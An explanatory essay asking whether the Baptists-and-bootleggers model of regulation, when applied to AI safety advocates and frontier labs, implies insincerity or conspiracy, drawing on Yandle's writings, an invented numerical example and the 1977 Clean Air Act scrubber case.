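# Does the Baptists-and-bootleggers model accuse AI safety advocates of bad faith?

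## What the model says about motives and contact

The Baptists-and-bootleggers model is a theory in political economy about why some regulations last. The American economist Bruce Yandle proposed it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The name comes from his example of Sunday closing laws, once common in the United States, which forbid bars and liquor stores to trade on Sundays. Baptists, who belong to a Protestant denomination with a long tradition of abstinence, support the law because they think drinking is wrong, especially on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day while people still want to drink, so they sell more, probably at higher prices. A politician who votes for the law pleases both groups and can defend the vote by mentioning only the Baptists.

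Economists have since applied both words well beyond alcohol. In the model, a Baptist is any person or group, religious or not, that publicly supports a rule for moral or public-interest reasons. A bootlegger is any person or firm that supports a rule because they expect to profit from it, and the word does not imply lawbreaking. For example, an electric utility is a bootlegger if it lobbies for a clean-energy mandate for the sake of its earnings. The model is also called "bootleggers and Baptists".

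In arguments over AI regulation, the Baptist is usually a safety advocate, meaning a person or group that calls for rules or restraint because of harm that advanced AI might do. The bootlegger is usually a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models. A licensing rule that only large labs can afford would leave them with less competition. People who draw the comparison often mean it as an accusation that the advocates do not believe what they say or are in league with the companies, and advocates often rebut it as one. Whether the model supports either accusation depends on what Yandle wrote in the short founding text and what he and a co-author wrote later.

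### Shared interest, insincerity and conspiracy

Suppose a town has a Sunday closing law that the Baptist minister campaigned for and the local bootlegger profits from. Those facts show only that the two men's interests coincide.

A different minister might drink in private, think the Sabbath is a superstition, and campaign because campaigning brings more people to church. He doesn't believe the reasons he gives in public. A critic who says so is accusing him of insincerity, and can do that without mentioning the bootlegger.

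A devout minister could also secretly agree with the bootlegger that the minister will preach, the bootlegger will pay for the handbills, and neither will mention the other. A critic who claims that advocates and firms have secretly agreed to pursue a rule together is making a conspiracy charge. This differs from a charge of insincerity, because the minister may conspire with the bootlegger and still believe every word of his sermon.

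These claims also require different evidence. A critic can tell whether interests coincide by reading the rule and working out who gains. To support a charge of insincerity, the critic needs evidence of what someone believes, such as a private remark that contradicts their public ones. To support a charge of conspiracy, the critic needs evidence that the parties dealt with each other, such as a meeting, a payment, or a plan they both kept quiet.

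Contact without secrecy falls between shared interest and conspiracy. Two groups form a tacit coalition when they push for the same rule separately, without an agreement. They form an explicit coalition when there is contact, shared planning or money between them, whether or not they do this openly. An explicit coalition that lists its members on its letterhead is not a conspiracy.

### One paragraph in 1983

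Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law, when he wrote the 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. Most of its five pages are about another question, when a government can hope to get rid of bad rules. Yandle had first thought that regulators chose expensive rules by mistake and that economists could teach them better. But in 1976 he began reviewing other agencies' proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, and found that many regulators knew quite a bit of economics. Even more surprising, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that his office would succeed in removing a few.

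Yandle now assumed that regulators were minimizing their own costs from making mistakes, enforcing rules and annoying legislators. Firms and workers, he assumed, wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. He then gives his famous example in a few sentences. Bootleggers support Sunday closing laws, and Baptists support the same laws "and lobby vigorously for them". "Both parties gain", and the regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle adds that the theory is not new, and that such efforts do best when the remedy for a widespread public worry also shifts resources from one group to another, as from bartenders to bootleggers. A little later he warns that full-scale deregulation will be rare when "the Baptists and the bootleggers vote together".

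Yandle says little else about motives or contact. He does not state that the Baptists are sincere or whether the two groups have ever met, and he leaves the reader to work out why the Baptists support the law. He names no town, campaign or bootlegger. Richard McKenzie, an economist who worked with him at Clemson University, reread the article decades later. In a tribute that opens Boudreaux and Meiners's collection *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), McKenzie recalls his surprise at finding "only a passing reference" to the idea's history and meaning, and supposes that he must have picked up the details over coffee with colleagues.

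Readers have generally inferred that the Baptists are sincere and that their coalition with the bootleggers is tacit. Yandle's article doesn't state either point explicitly, but it gives reasonable grounds for both.

If Yandle accuses anyone of misleading the public, he accuses industry and labor, which can use a well-built regulation to hold off competitors while citizens suppose that it exists only for their good. The Baptists contribute the worry about alcohol, which he calls an "overarching public concern" and treats as a real one. He puts "solution" in quotation marks, so he doubts the remedy rather than the sincerity of the people who are worried. The example would also lose its point if the Baptists were privately indifferent to drink, because it would then be an unremarkable story about two groups of opportunists.

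The explanation does not require the two groups to have any agreement. The bootlegger and the Baptist both gain from the law even if they have never spoken and the Baptist does not know that the bootlegger exists, and the regulator has his own reasons. Yandle ends by describing regulation as a market, the product of thousands of transactions, and two buyers in a market can push up demand for the same thing without ever meeting. Drawing on the early twentieth-century economist Philip Wicksteed, McKenzie makes the related point that in ordinary markets a seller of sweaters has no reason to care whether the buyer will wear them or give them to the homeless. An alliance would also be awkward in the model's own example, because the bootlegger is a criminal whose trade the Baptists want to end, and a known alliance would embarrass the church and expose the bootlegger.

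Some of the evidence suggests that the two groups may have coordinated deliberately. "Vote together" could describe a planned bloc as well as strangers who happen to vote the same way. Yandle also describes regulation as the result of "a costly political exchange", though he seems to mean dealings between organized groups and politicians who need resources to get elected. And McKenzie remembers Yandle drawing on talk from his youth in Georgia, where people commonly said that bootleggers in the woods would support the Baptist churches' campaigns. "Support" might mean votes or money. McKenzie's account is a secondhand memory of local gossip, so it is weak evidence, but it is enough to keep the tacit reading an inference.

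People close to Yandle have since described the coalition as tacit. A 2008 article on the tobacco settlement, published in the libertarian Cato Institute's *Regulation*, calls the 1983 idea an "implicit coalition". Boudreaux and Meiners, both former colleagues of Yandle, describe policy making as an "odd, often unintentional, combination" of reformers and special interests. The economist Adam Smith, Yandle's grandson and co-author, said in a 2014 *Author Interview* with the blog Rick Reviews Books that under Prohibition the two groups had "aligned interests" and that the Baptists were "kind of oblivious" to what the bootleggers gained.

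Even friendly summaries can be imprecise about whether the two groups coordinate. The blurb for a video lecture by Yandle, also titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, says the groups "work together" on regulation and, a few lines later, describes them as groups "who would never meet together". The two phrases are consistent if "work together" means only that the groups' efforts add up, but a reader who stops at the first will think they conspire.

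### Money, monitoring and costumes in 1999

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle supplied much of what the first article had left out. He claims that social regulation, which covers matters like health, safety and the environment, lasts when "two distinctly different groups" both demand it. He now gives the Baptists a motive, saying that they endorsed the Sunday bans fervently and on moral grounds. The bootleggers did not have to do anything, and he writes that they "tolerated the actions gleefully".

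The article's harshest phrase about motive, "simply in it for the money", describes the bootleggers. A critic who cites Yandle when using the phrase against a safety advocate has applied it to the wrong group. Yandle writes that the bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of their expected profits, and he later argues that neither moral persuasion nor campaign contributions is enough on its own. In this account the money goes to politicians, and he does not suggest that any of it reaches the Baptists.

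He is also careful about how far the two groups agree. Baptists might well favor a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because it would take away their customers. Bootleggers want a ban on legal selling. The two groups' interests overlap only on that rule and its details.

Yandle calls it important to the theory that bootleggers "can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement" of the restriction. Bootleggers can do this without having arranged anything with the Baptists, just as a shopkeeper can rely on a watchful neighbor to call the police. The remark is better read as indirect evidence that the Baptists are sincere. Nobody in the story pays them to watch the saloons after the law has passed, so they must keep watching because they still care. This is one reason a profit-seeker may be better served by a believer than by someone hired to support the restriction.

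Two of the article's cases follow the Sunday pattern closely. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that strip sulfur from exhaust gas, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Groups with a stake in high-sulfur eastern coal celebrated because the rule took away the advantage of low-sulfur western coal. Most environmental groups also celebrated.

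In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Yandle quotes, the rules closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to logging, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but it earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81 percent from a year earlier. Yandle notes that the company employed wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. He reports that environmentalists and timber owners both had something to celebrate, but he reports no dealings between them. Nothing in either case gives a reason to think that the environmentalists cared less about owls or clean air than they claimed.

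With the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, Yandle writes that "unlike previous B&B episodes", "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". Members of Congress from oil-producing areas were attacking a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association, which badly needed an argument for keeping the subsidy, took up global warming. It joined forces with the Renewable Fuels Association and advertised ethanol for Earth Day 1998 as good for the climate. The Secretary of Agriculture, Dan Glickman, "donned Baptist clothing" and made the same case, and the subsidy survived.

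This passage comes closer to a charge of insincerity than any other in the early articles. Yandle aims it at a trade association that had found a moral argument for a position it already held, and at officials who helped, but not at the environmental groups that had wanted a climate treaty all along. He does argue that the treaty would do little for the climate because emissions from developing countries would largely offset the promised cuts, which plenty of people would dispute. If he is right, the treaty's supporters were backing a poor instrument, but they could still have believed in it sincerely. The phrase "unlike previous B&B episodes" also suggests Yandle thought the bootleggers in the earlier cases had not been pretending to be Baptists.

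Yandle describes at least one case without deciding whether a company's change of position was sincere or self-interested. In June 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the treaty. Friends of the Earth claimed credit, saying that Shell had given way to public pressure. The chairman of Shell's British parent talked about developing the gas industry in countries with large coal reserves, and natural gas stood to gain from any treaty that penalized coal. Shell may have changed its views, seen an opportunity in the gas market, or both, and its conduct would have looked the same.

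Yandle presents his model as a small addition to existing theories of regulation. Economists had already written about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry rather than the public. George Stigler then tried to predict which of many competing groups would do the capturing, and Sam Peltzman pointed out that regulators have to balance the demands on them, so no group gets everything. Yandle adds an account of how public-interest arguments can end up serving private interests. He is explaining why a rule wins support, and for that purpose it is enough that somebody makes the moral argument and voters find it persuasive. If anyone in the model is a hypocrite, it is most likely the politician. In the economist Russ Roberts's version, which the economics website Econlib summarizes, the politician lifts one hand to heaven while talking about morality and collects the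 bootleggers' contributions with the other.

### Four modes in the 2014 book

Yandle and his grandson, Smith, turned the idea into a book, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014). It defines bootleggers as people who take political action for economic gain. Baptists take part in group action "driven by an avowed higher moral purpose", or by a desire to serve the public interest. The word "driven" suggests that Baptists are sincere, since a purpose can drive people only if they have it, but "avowed" leaves some doubt, since people can avow a purpose they don't have.

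Art Carden, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, quotes a similarly ambiguous line from its opening pages, which says a public-spirited group can "wrap a self-interested lobbying effort in a cloak of respectability". The cloak hides the lobbyist's interest, and the people who provide it are, in the book's words, "seeking the same result". Carden expects readers to object to the implication that the two groups consciously join forces, and he answers that the authors "are not proposing that actual Baptists and bootleggers actually work together". In his summary, Baptists sometimes enable bootleggers "unwittingly".

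The word "sometimes" allows for other cases, which the book sorts into four modes: covert, non-cooperative, cooperative and coordinated. Reviewers do not all describe these modes the same way.

In the covert mode, the bootlegger makes the moral argument itself, so no separate moral group has to be present. Brian Sloboda's 2017 review, also titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that asks for trade restrictions in the name of protecting consumers from shoddy imports, and so gets rid of foreign competitors. The corn growers of 1998 fit just as well. The bootlegger's interest is often poorly hidden, as anyone could guess what the National Corn Growers Association stood to gain from its name.

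The reviewers disagree about the non-cooperative mode. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, describes it as bootleggers and Baptists pursuing the same goal separately. Mitch Kokai says much the same in *Carolina Journal*, but the foundation publishes that journal, so his account is hardly independent. Sloboda describes a narrower case, in which one of the groups splits and one side of the split allies with the other group, as when firms with a new technology join moral campaigners against firms with an old one. That seems to involve contact. The simpler reading, that the groups act separately, looks better, partly because of the name and partly because economists use "non-cooperative" for situations where the parties make no binding agreement. The two readings may be compatible, since a split in an industry may put some firms on the campaigners' side of a question without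 any contact between them. On the simpler reading, the Sunday closing law and the spotted owl are both examples of the non-cooperative mode.

In the cooperative mode, bootleggers support Baptist groups directly. Carden reports from the book that Walmart, during the debate over the Affordable Care Act (the American health insurance reform of 2010), gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and signed a letter with it and a trade union. The act might have raised the costs of Walmart's rivals. *The Bootlegger/Baptist theory of regulation*, published on the religious website Patheos, describes an alliance between the casino owner Sheldon Adelson and Southern Baptists, formed with the help of Senator Lindsey Graham. Adelson wanted to outlaw online gambling because it threatened his business. The Southern Baptists were plainly sincere partners in this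 explicit coalition, since they objected to all gambling, including the kind in Adelson's casinos.

The relationship between bootleggers and Baptists can be worse than cooperation. Carden notes that some Baptist groups form on their own, some receive generous donations from bootleggers, and some are "simply Astroturf groups created by special interests", meaning fake grassroots groups. An Astroturf group may have a stated purpose that nobody actually holds.

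The coordinated mode adds a third party, the government. The book describes this mode, in a passage that *Carolina Journal* quotes, as "government-led coalition building" in support of cartels that cover entire sectors of the economy and the agencies that govern them. *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists*, an earlier study by Yandle and colleagues, had already argued that the two groups' interests often conflict, and that a political broker, the "televangelist" of the title, can strike a bargain that they would not reach by themselves. That study examined the 1998 settlement between the big American cigarette companies and 46 state attorneys general. Sloboda's example of the coordinated mode is President Clinton, who brought the housing industry together with campaigners for home ownership to press for changes in lending standards. Sloboda classes the Affordable Care Act as cooperative,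 while *Carolina Journal* makes it the main example of the coordinated mode.

Smith's account supports *Carolina Journal*. In *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS* (2015), he treats the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services as the televangelists and describes the coalition. In January 2009 the American Cancer Society, the American Medical Association, the drug makers' trade association, a health insurer, a union and a consumer group issued a joint statement calling for reform. In March the president met business and labor leaders, consumer advocates and well-known lobbyists, who called themselves "strange bedfellows". All of this was public. Hospital lobbyists worked less publicly, meeting Senator Max Baucus and other leading legislators to defeat the proposal for a government-run insurer that would compete with private ones. Smith mentions no Baptists at those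 meetings, so any hidden bargaining in his account was between firms and politicians.

Smith's Baptists seem to have been sincere. His chief example is the *Economist*, which backed the bill because it thought universal coverage was a moral duty and hoped that costs would fall. A week later, it complained that the bill did almost nothing about costs. Smith faults the newspaper for its optimism but never suggests that it was pretending. The Mercatus Center writes in a summary of his paper that moral groups often enable bootleggers "even while intending to oppose them".

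The reviewers distinguish the four modes by how the two groups deal with each other. Readers must infer from the examples whether a mode involves sincerity or secrecy.

| Mode | Example | Are the Baptists sincere? | Is there contact? | Is anything hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Corn growers invoke the climate to save a subsidy | There may be no Baptist, only a bootlegger who talks like one | None needed | The speaker's main motive |
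| Non-cooperative | Sunday closing law; spotted owl rules | Presumably yes | No, on the likelier reading | There are no dealings to hide |
| Cooperative | Walmart and a think tank; Adelson and the Southern Baptists | Usually; a front group is the exception | Yes | Not in these examples, though a donor can stay anonymous |
| Coordinated | The coalition for the Affordable Care Act | Apparently, on Smith's account | Yes, through a politician or an agency | Some of the bargaining between firms and politicians |

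The model therefore requires neither insincerity nor conspiracy. In the non-cooperative mode, devout Baptists and silent bootleggers get their law without lying or meeting. The later versions allow for both: an astroturf group would justify a charge of insincerity, and a firm that secretly agreed a campaign with an advocacy group and paid for it would justify a charge of conspiracy. But the model alone can't identify which mode a given coalition is in. A moral constituency and a financial one support the same rule whether or not anyone has lied or conspired, so showing that both support it, in AI or any other field, doesn't prove any part of the accusation.

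Smith expects more contact between Baptists and bootleggers than there used to be. He told Rick Reviews Books that they are now "recognizing one another" and forming stronger coalitions. He also wants to draw attention to the "bad work" that Baptists do in creating opportunities for cronyism, and the book recommends embarrassing them for it. This is a serious complaint about the consequences of what Baptists do, and it applies even to those who are completely sincere.

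### A little of both

It is not always easy to tell who is a Baptist and who is a bootlegger. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* lists the American Medical Association, which signed the joint statement on health reform, among the important Baptist groups. Smith places the association's leaders among "the elite of the Bootlegger interests". Each label has some merit, because doctors can believe that more people should have medical care and also expect to be paid for providing it.

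An older case in the book has the same ambiguity. In late nineteenth-century London, as Carden retells it, bar owners and Methodists both opposed the Salvation Army. The bar owners disliked its campaign against drink. The Methodists, who fill the Baptist role, pressed for enforcement of ordinances that required permits for religious parades and noisy street gatherings. But the Salvation Army had also been drawing members away from their congregations, so a Methodist who complained about the noise may have sincerely objected to it and also worried about losing members.

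A person can hold a moral view about a rule and also stand to gain from it. Smith and Yandle think this mixed role is normal. "We are all at least a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist", they write at the end of their book. If they are right, a charge of insincerity is harder to support, because a person who gains from a rule may still believe in it. Their view also partly supports the accuser, since it implies that nobody's motives are purely moral.

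Yandle took this attitude when he wrote about AI. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), an essay for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license AI systems. Yandle treats Altman's appeal to public safety as the Baptist part and allows that it "may well be altruistic—who can know?" He thinks the appeal also shows that Altman is a potential bootlegger, because a market sheltered by the government would favor a firm that arrived early and helped write the standards. He counts Microsoft and Google, which made similar appeals, as potential bootleggers too.

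He also objects that companies, interest groups and officials now meet continuously. He singles out regulatory "sandboxes", where firms try out new products alongside regulators and may learn what their competitors are building. He expects cartel-like behavior to follow, but he does not allege a secret agreement. He writes that in AI, bootleggers and Baptists "now sit together in the open". The individuals whose motives he weighs all run large companies, and he does not discuss the motives of safety advocates who don't.

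## How sincere support serves a profit-seeker without any agreement

The minister and the bootlegger behind a Sunday closing law never have to meet, publicly or privately. We can see why by following the law from the first sermon to the first arrest and asking what the two men and the politician each need to know and want.

### From sermon to arrest

The minister preaches that it is wrong to sell drink on the Lord's day, and his congregation collects signatures. He has to want the law and give a moral reason for it, but he does not have to know that anyone will profit from it. The bootlegger can gain without taking any part in the campaign. Few legislators would vote for a law that a bootlegger had openly requested, but the campaign gives the same law a respectable purpose. In his 1999 article, Yandle writes that Baptists do well when their message forms "a visible foundation for political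 action".

A state legislator then decides to back the law. She needs to know that the campaign is popular and that she can repeat its reasons in public. Yandle says the moral appeal also lets her voters feel better by endorsing accepted values in the voting booth. The economist Dwight Lee explains on Econlib that this feeling can count for so much because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gives up almost nothing by using it to express anger or approval. The legislator may also know that bootleggers will contribute to her next campaign. If she does, she is the only person in the story who has to know about both the moral campaign and the bootleggers' money, and she has no reason to tell the minister about the money.

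The bootlegger gets involved when someone drafts the law. He wants it to forbid selling alcohol but not drinking it, and he may send a lawyer to the capitol to secure that wording. In industry, most of the money is in details like these. Yandle lists some that firms like, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, which protect the owners of old plants. A firm with a patent on a cleaning device will prefer a rule that requires the device over one that sets a target and lets competitors find a cheaper way to meet it. The firm has to know that a campaign is under way and read the draft. The campaigners may never notice the clause, or they may notice it and accept it.

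After the law has passed, somebody has to see that people obey it. The minister hears that a saloon is serving at the back door and calls the sheriff. The bootlegger only has to expect that the minister will know the law and care about it. In Yandle's modern version, environmental groups like federal statutes partly because suing a company over a technical violation is easier than proving in an ordinary lawsuit that its pollution did damage. Each suit also helps the established firms that the statute shelters, whether or not the groups have considered this.

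The minister has the law he wanted, and the bootlegger profits from it, even though the minister believed everything he said and never met the bootlegger.

Lee doubts that the bootlegger is always needed. Yandle and Smith compare a moral appeal with no hidden financial beneficiary to a sailboat without a breeze, and Lee offers as a counterexample the laws many places have against "price gouging" after a natural disaster. Local merchants have little to gain from these laws, which hold down their own prices too. Politicians pass them anyway because voters detest people who sell expensive generators after a hurricane. Lee seems right, but a firm's help can still greatly improve the chances of a moral campaign that might succeed on its own, and that improvement makes the firm's lobbying worth paying for.

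### An example with invented numbers

In this example, whose figures are invented, a rule would be worth 100 to a firm, and lobbying for it costs 10. If only the firm lobbies, the rule passes with probability 0.05, because hardly anyone wants to do the firm a favor. If only a moral group campaigns, the probability is 0.20, and if both act, it is 0.50. The firm's average gain is the probability times 100, minus 10 if it lobbies.

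| Who acts | Chance that the rule passes | Firm's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The firm only | 0.05 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| The moral group only | 0.20 | 20 |
| Both, separately | 0.50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Both, and the press exposes contact between them | 0.10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Without a moral campaign, the firm should not lobby, since lobbying alone loses it 5 on average. Once a campaign is under way, the firm can expect 20 if it does nothing and 40 if it also lobbies, so it gains 20 by lobbying. To make that decision, it only needs to know that the campaign exists, which it can learn from the newspaper.

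The firm's gain depends on the two efforts achieving more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. If the chances only added up, the rule would pass with probability 0.25 when both acted. The firm's lobbying would then add only 0.05, as it does when the firm acts alone, and the firm would again lose 5. Yandle's claim that neither moral persuasion nor campaign money can succeed alone is a strong version of this assumption. Where the assumption is false, the mechanism gives a firm much less reason to join.

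Suppose the firm contacts the moral group and a reporter finds out. Voters decide the whole campaign was a front, and its chance of success falls to 0.10. The firm's average result is now 0, which is 20 less than if it had left the campaigners alone. The moral group also loses, because its chance by itself was 0.20. If meeting adds nothing to what the two can achieve separately, it exposes both to this risk for no benefit, so a careful firm would avoid contact.

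The starting figures may overstate the moral group's chance of succeeding alone relative to the firm's. An article from the Cato Institute argues that bootleggers acting alone will probably do better than Baptists acting alone. Swapping the two figures gives the firm a chance of 0.20 alone and the moral group 0.05. The firm would then lobby even without a campaign, for an average gain of 10. With a campaign, it could expect 5 by doing nothing and 40 by lobbying, so joining in would gain it 35. The firm therefore has more reason to join than before, and it still doesn't need the campaigners' agreement.

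### When the firm pays the moral group

Contact can be worth the risk if it changes what the moral group can do, most obviously by giving it money. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, models this case mathematically. The bootleggers are rent-seekers, meaning that they spend resources to profit from government favor rather than from making something people want to buy. The Baptists care about the public interest and lobby for it. The bootleggers can do their own lobbying and can also subsidize the Baptists' lobbying. Shogren finds that the subsidy that serves the bootleggers best is above zero unless a particular set of conditions holds.

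The invented example illustrates the reasoning, though the figures are not Shogren's. Suppose the firm gives the moral group 5, the group spends it on advertising, and the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The firm has paid 5 for an average gain of 10, so it can now expect 45 instead of 40. It should keep giving as long as each extra unit brings back more than one unit on average. It should give nothing if even the first unit would bring back less than it cost. That could happen if the group had already persuaded everyone it could reach, or if it raised less from its own members once the firm's money arrived.

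Secrecy also adds a risk. If a secret gift became public and the chance of success fell to 0.10, the firm would have spent 15 on lobbying and the gift for an average return of 10, a loss of 5. On these figures, the gift is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one in ten. A gift that nobody objects to can be made openly, which avoids this risk.

Shogren's model therefore gives firms a reason to pay moral groups, which counts against the view that Baptists and bootleggers never have dealings with each other. It gives much less support to the charge that the moral groups are insincere, because Shogren describes them as public-interest minded and the money pays for more of a campaign they already wanted to run.

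Shogren also concludes that the subsidy creates a "moral smoke screen" that makes it extremely hard for outsiders to tell rent-seeking from public-interest work. He thinks economists may have underestimated the amount of rent-seeking for this reason. Watching a moral group campaign can't show whether it is subsidized, so its critics and defenders would both have to look at the accounts.

### The scrubber rule of 1977

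Yandle thought the scrubber provision of the 1977 Clean Air Act should win "the bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s". The case is useful because lawyers and historians have since examined who wanted the provision and why.

In the best-known account, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, the Yale legal scholars Ackerman and Hassler (1981) argued that producers of high-sulfur eastern coal and environmental groups had between them brought about a requirement to scrub, although washing coal before burning it would have been cheaper. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case based largely on their research, sets out the sequence of events.

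In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, a unit of energy. A utility could meet the limit by installing a scrubber or by buying low-sulfur coal, most of which came from the West. The 1977 law also required the agency to set a percentage cut in emissions. The agency could set the percentage so high that only a scrubber would achieve it, though the law did not name scrubbers. A utility that had to scrub anyway would have little reason to pay for coal from far away, so eastern producers would keep their customers.

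The environmental groups favored scrubbers before the eastern coal producers did. Utilities had proposed to deal with local pollution by building smokestacks up to 1,000 feet high and saving cleaner fuel for days when the weather trapped the smoke. Environmental groups sued to stop them, and came to see compulsory scrubbers as the best remedy for the utilities' delays. A chapter of the Navajo tribe also went to court for scrubbers at plants near Four Corners in the Southwest, where eastern coal was never going to compete. Then in 1976, congressional staff who wanted to protect regions with clean air proposed requiring scrubbers at every new plant. The eastern producers, who had been allied with the utilities in trying to weaken pollution standards, saw what they could gain and changed sides. This is the order we would expect if a firm joins a campaign that other people have started for their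 own reasons.

Gibson (2014) looks more closely at motives in *They Reach an Audience We Do Not*, a historian's dissertation on unions and environmentalists that draws on the papers of the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups. He finds that the Club and its allies had several reasons to prefer scrubbers. They wanted utilities to use advanced pollution controls, and they did not want to encourage western coal, because companies were more likely to strip-mine it or take it from public land. Members also worried about their health and about haze over the landscape. One member wrote to the head of the EPA in 1979 to urge scrubbers on both grounds, while admitting that the cost was a serious concern. A hidden motive might well appear in the Club's own papers, but the letters Gibson quotes agree with what it said in public.

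Some evidence in the teaching case points the other way. Joseph Brecher, a lawyer speaking for the Sierra Club, complained that the 1971 standard made it hard for high-sulfur eastern coal to find a market, which is an odd complaint for an environmentalist to make about the dirtier fuel. The case also reports that leading environmental lawyers knew how expensive it could be to force one technology on an industry, and that they took up the coal producers' argument rather than campaign openly for a lower emission limit. Brecher was clearly using an argument he expected to appeal to others. He need not have been lying, since the Club did have reasons to want less western mining. But he and his colleagues knew who else would gain, so Adam Smith's description of the Baptists under Prohibition as "kind of oblivious" would not fit them.

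Gibson shows that environmentalists had plenty of contact with the United Mine Workers, whose members were concentrated in the high-sulfur states. The union had little interest in emissions for their own sake and wanted to bring jobs back to the East. It was hardly a front for the coal companies, since its support for scrubbers put it at odds with much of the coal and utility industries, as Illinois Issues (1979) reported. Environmentalists and the union also both supported controls on strip mining. In 1976 the union's president, Arnold Miller, quoted the Sierra Club's founder in the *New York Times* and joked that readers who disliked his views could "blame it on the Sierra Club". Gibson calls such alliances "marriages of convenience", and they were too public to be conspiracies.

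Gibson describes interests that lined up on the scrubber provision rather than a joint plan. On February 10, 1977, lobbyists for Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council testified to a Senate subcommittee on air pollution. So did Charlie Grimm, who spoke for 14,000 Ohio miners and told the senators that "the jobs being discussed are their jobs". Grimm asked for pollution-control technology so that utilities could keep burning Ohio coal. He also complained about "elitist" environmentalists, which suggests that he was not coordinating with them.

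Officials did much to bring the two causes together. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Political Entrepreneurs*, an article from *The Independent Review*, calls politicians who do this "the glue" in such coalitions. In the scrubber case, congressional staff wrote the provision, and the Carter administration, which wanted power plants to burn more coal, saw scrubbers as a way to win over environmentalists who might otherwise have fought the plan. In July 1977 the deputy head of the EPA (1977) announced, and may well have believed, that scrubbers were the best means of protecting public health from the switch to coal.

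The two sides came into conflict when the EPA wrote the detailed rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) reports that by early 1979 the agency seemed to be considering an emission limit below 1.2 pounds. The National Coal Association warned officials about the effect on eastern producers, and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and President Carter became involved. The limit stayed at 1.2. The Environmental Defense Fund sued over nine contacts between the agency and outsiders after the public comment period had closed. The Sierra Club sued because the rule let some plants remove only 70 percent of their sulfur dioxide instead of 90. About 90 utilities and related organizations sued because they considered the rule too strict. In April 1981 the court rejected all these challenges and found no proof of improper pressure from Byrd.

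The private meetings in the court record were between the coal industry, politicians and regulators, and an environmental group was suing over them. A critic looking for secret influence would find more evidence of it in those meetings than in anything the Sierra Club did with the miners.

The environmentalists might still have backed a bad rule. Ackerman and Hassler thought it would cost tens of billions of dollars more than necessary and make the air worse in some populous areas. Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former colleague, disagreed in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), which they wrote in a private capacity. They objected that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked a stricter draft from 1978, and they cited projections that the final rule would reduce emissions in every region compared with the 1971 standard, and by 14 percent nationally. Smith had managed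 one of the studies they relied on, so he was not a neutral judge. But if well-informed people could disagree about the rule's merits, an environmentalist could honestly have supported it.

### Conspiracies and invisible hands

The fact that some groups gained from the scrubber rule doesn't show that they planned it together. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticized what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a war or a depression means finding the people who had an interest in it and planned it. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought that their plans seldom work out as they intend, because other people react to them, and that social science should mainly study the effects that nobody intended. In one of his examples, a man urgently wants to buy a house. He doesn't want house prices in the district to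 rise, but he tends to push them up by entering the market as a buyer. An existing owner can profit from this without having arranged anything with him.

Robert Nozick later named two opposite kinds of explanation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed arose from the actions of people who did not have it in mind. A hidden-hand explanation traces seemingly unconnected facts to somebody's design. Conspiracy theories, some of which are true, are hidden-hand explanations.

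Nozick describes filters, which are processes that let through only the things that fit a pattern. A filter may best explain why moral groups and profit-seekers so often support the same rule. If, among the many rules people propose, those with only moral support or only financial support tend to fail or lapse, then most of the rules that last will have both, even if nobody brought the two sides together. Yandle writes that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". If a filter is at work, someone who studies only successful rules would find them everywhere and could easily mistake the result for a habit of collusion.

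The mechanism does not fit Nozick's definition perfectly. The minister and the bootlegger both want the law and work for it, so the law is an intended result. The bootlegger may also understand the whole pattern, including the minister's part in it. But nobody has to design the combination of their efforts. The minister does not intend the bootlegger's profit any more than Popper's buyer intends to enrich the neighbors, even if he learns of it, provided that he wants the law for other reasons. Knowing about the profit may give him a reason to reconsider the details of the law, but it does not mean he is conspiring with the bootlegger.

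Defenders of the model have not always made clear that it requires no agreement. They speak of "coalitions", "alliances" and "partners", and people usually form a coalition by agreeing to. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, Smith and Yandle describe Baptists and bootleggers as "locked into a successful coalition", which suggests a much closer tie than two groups that separately want the same law. A reader could reasonably take this for an accusation of collusion.

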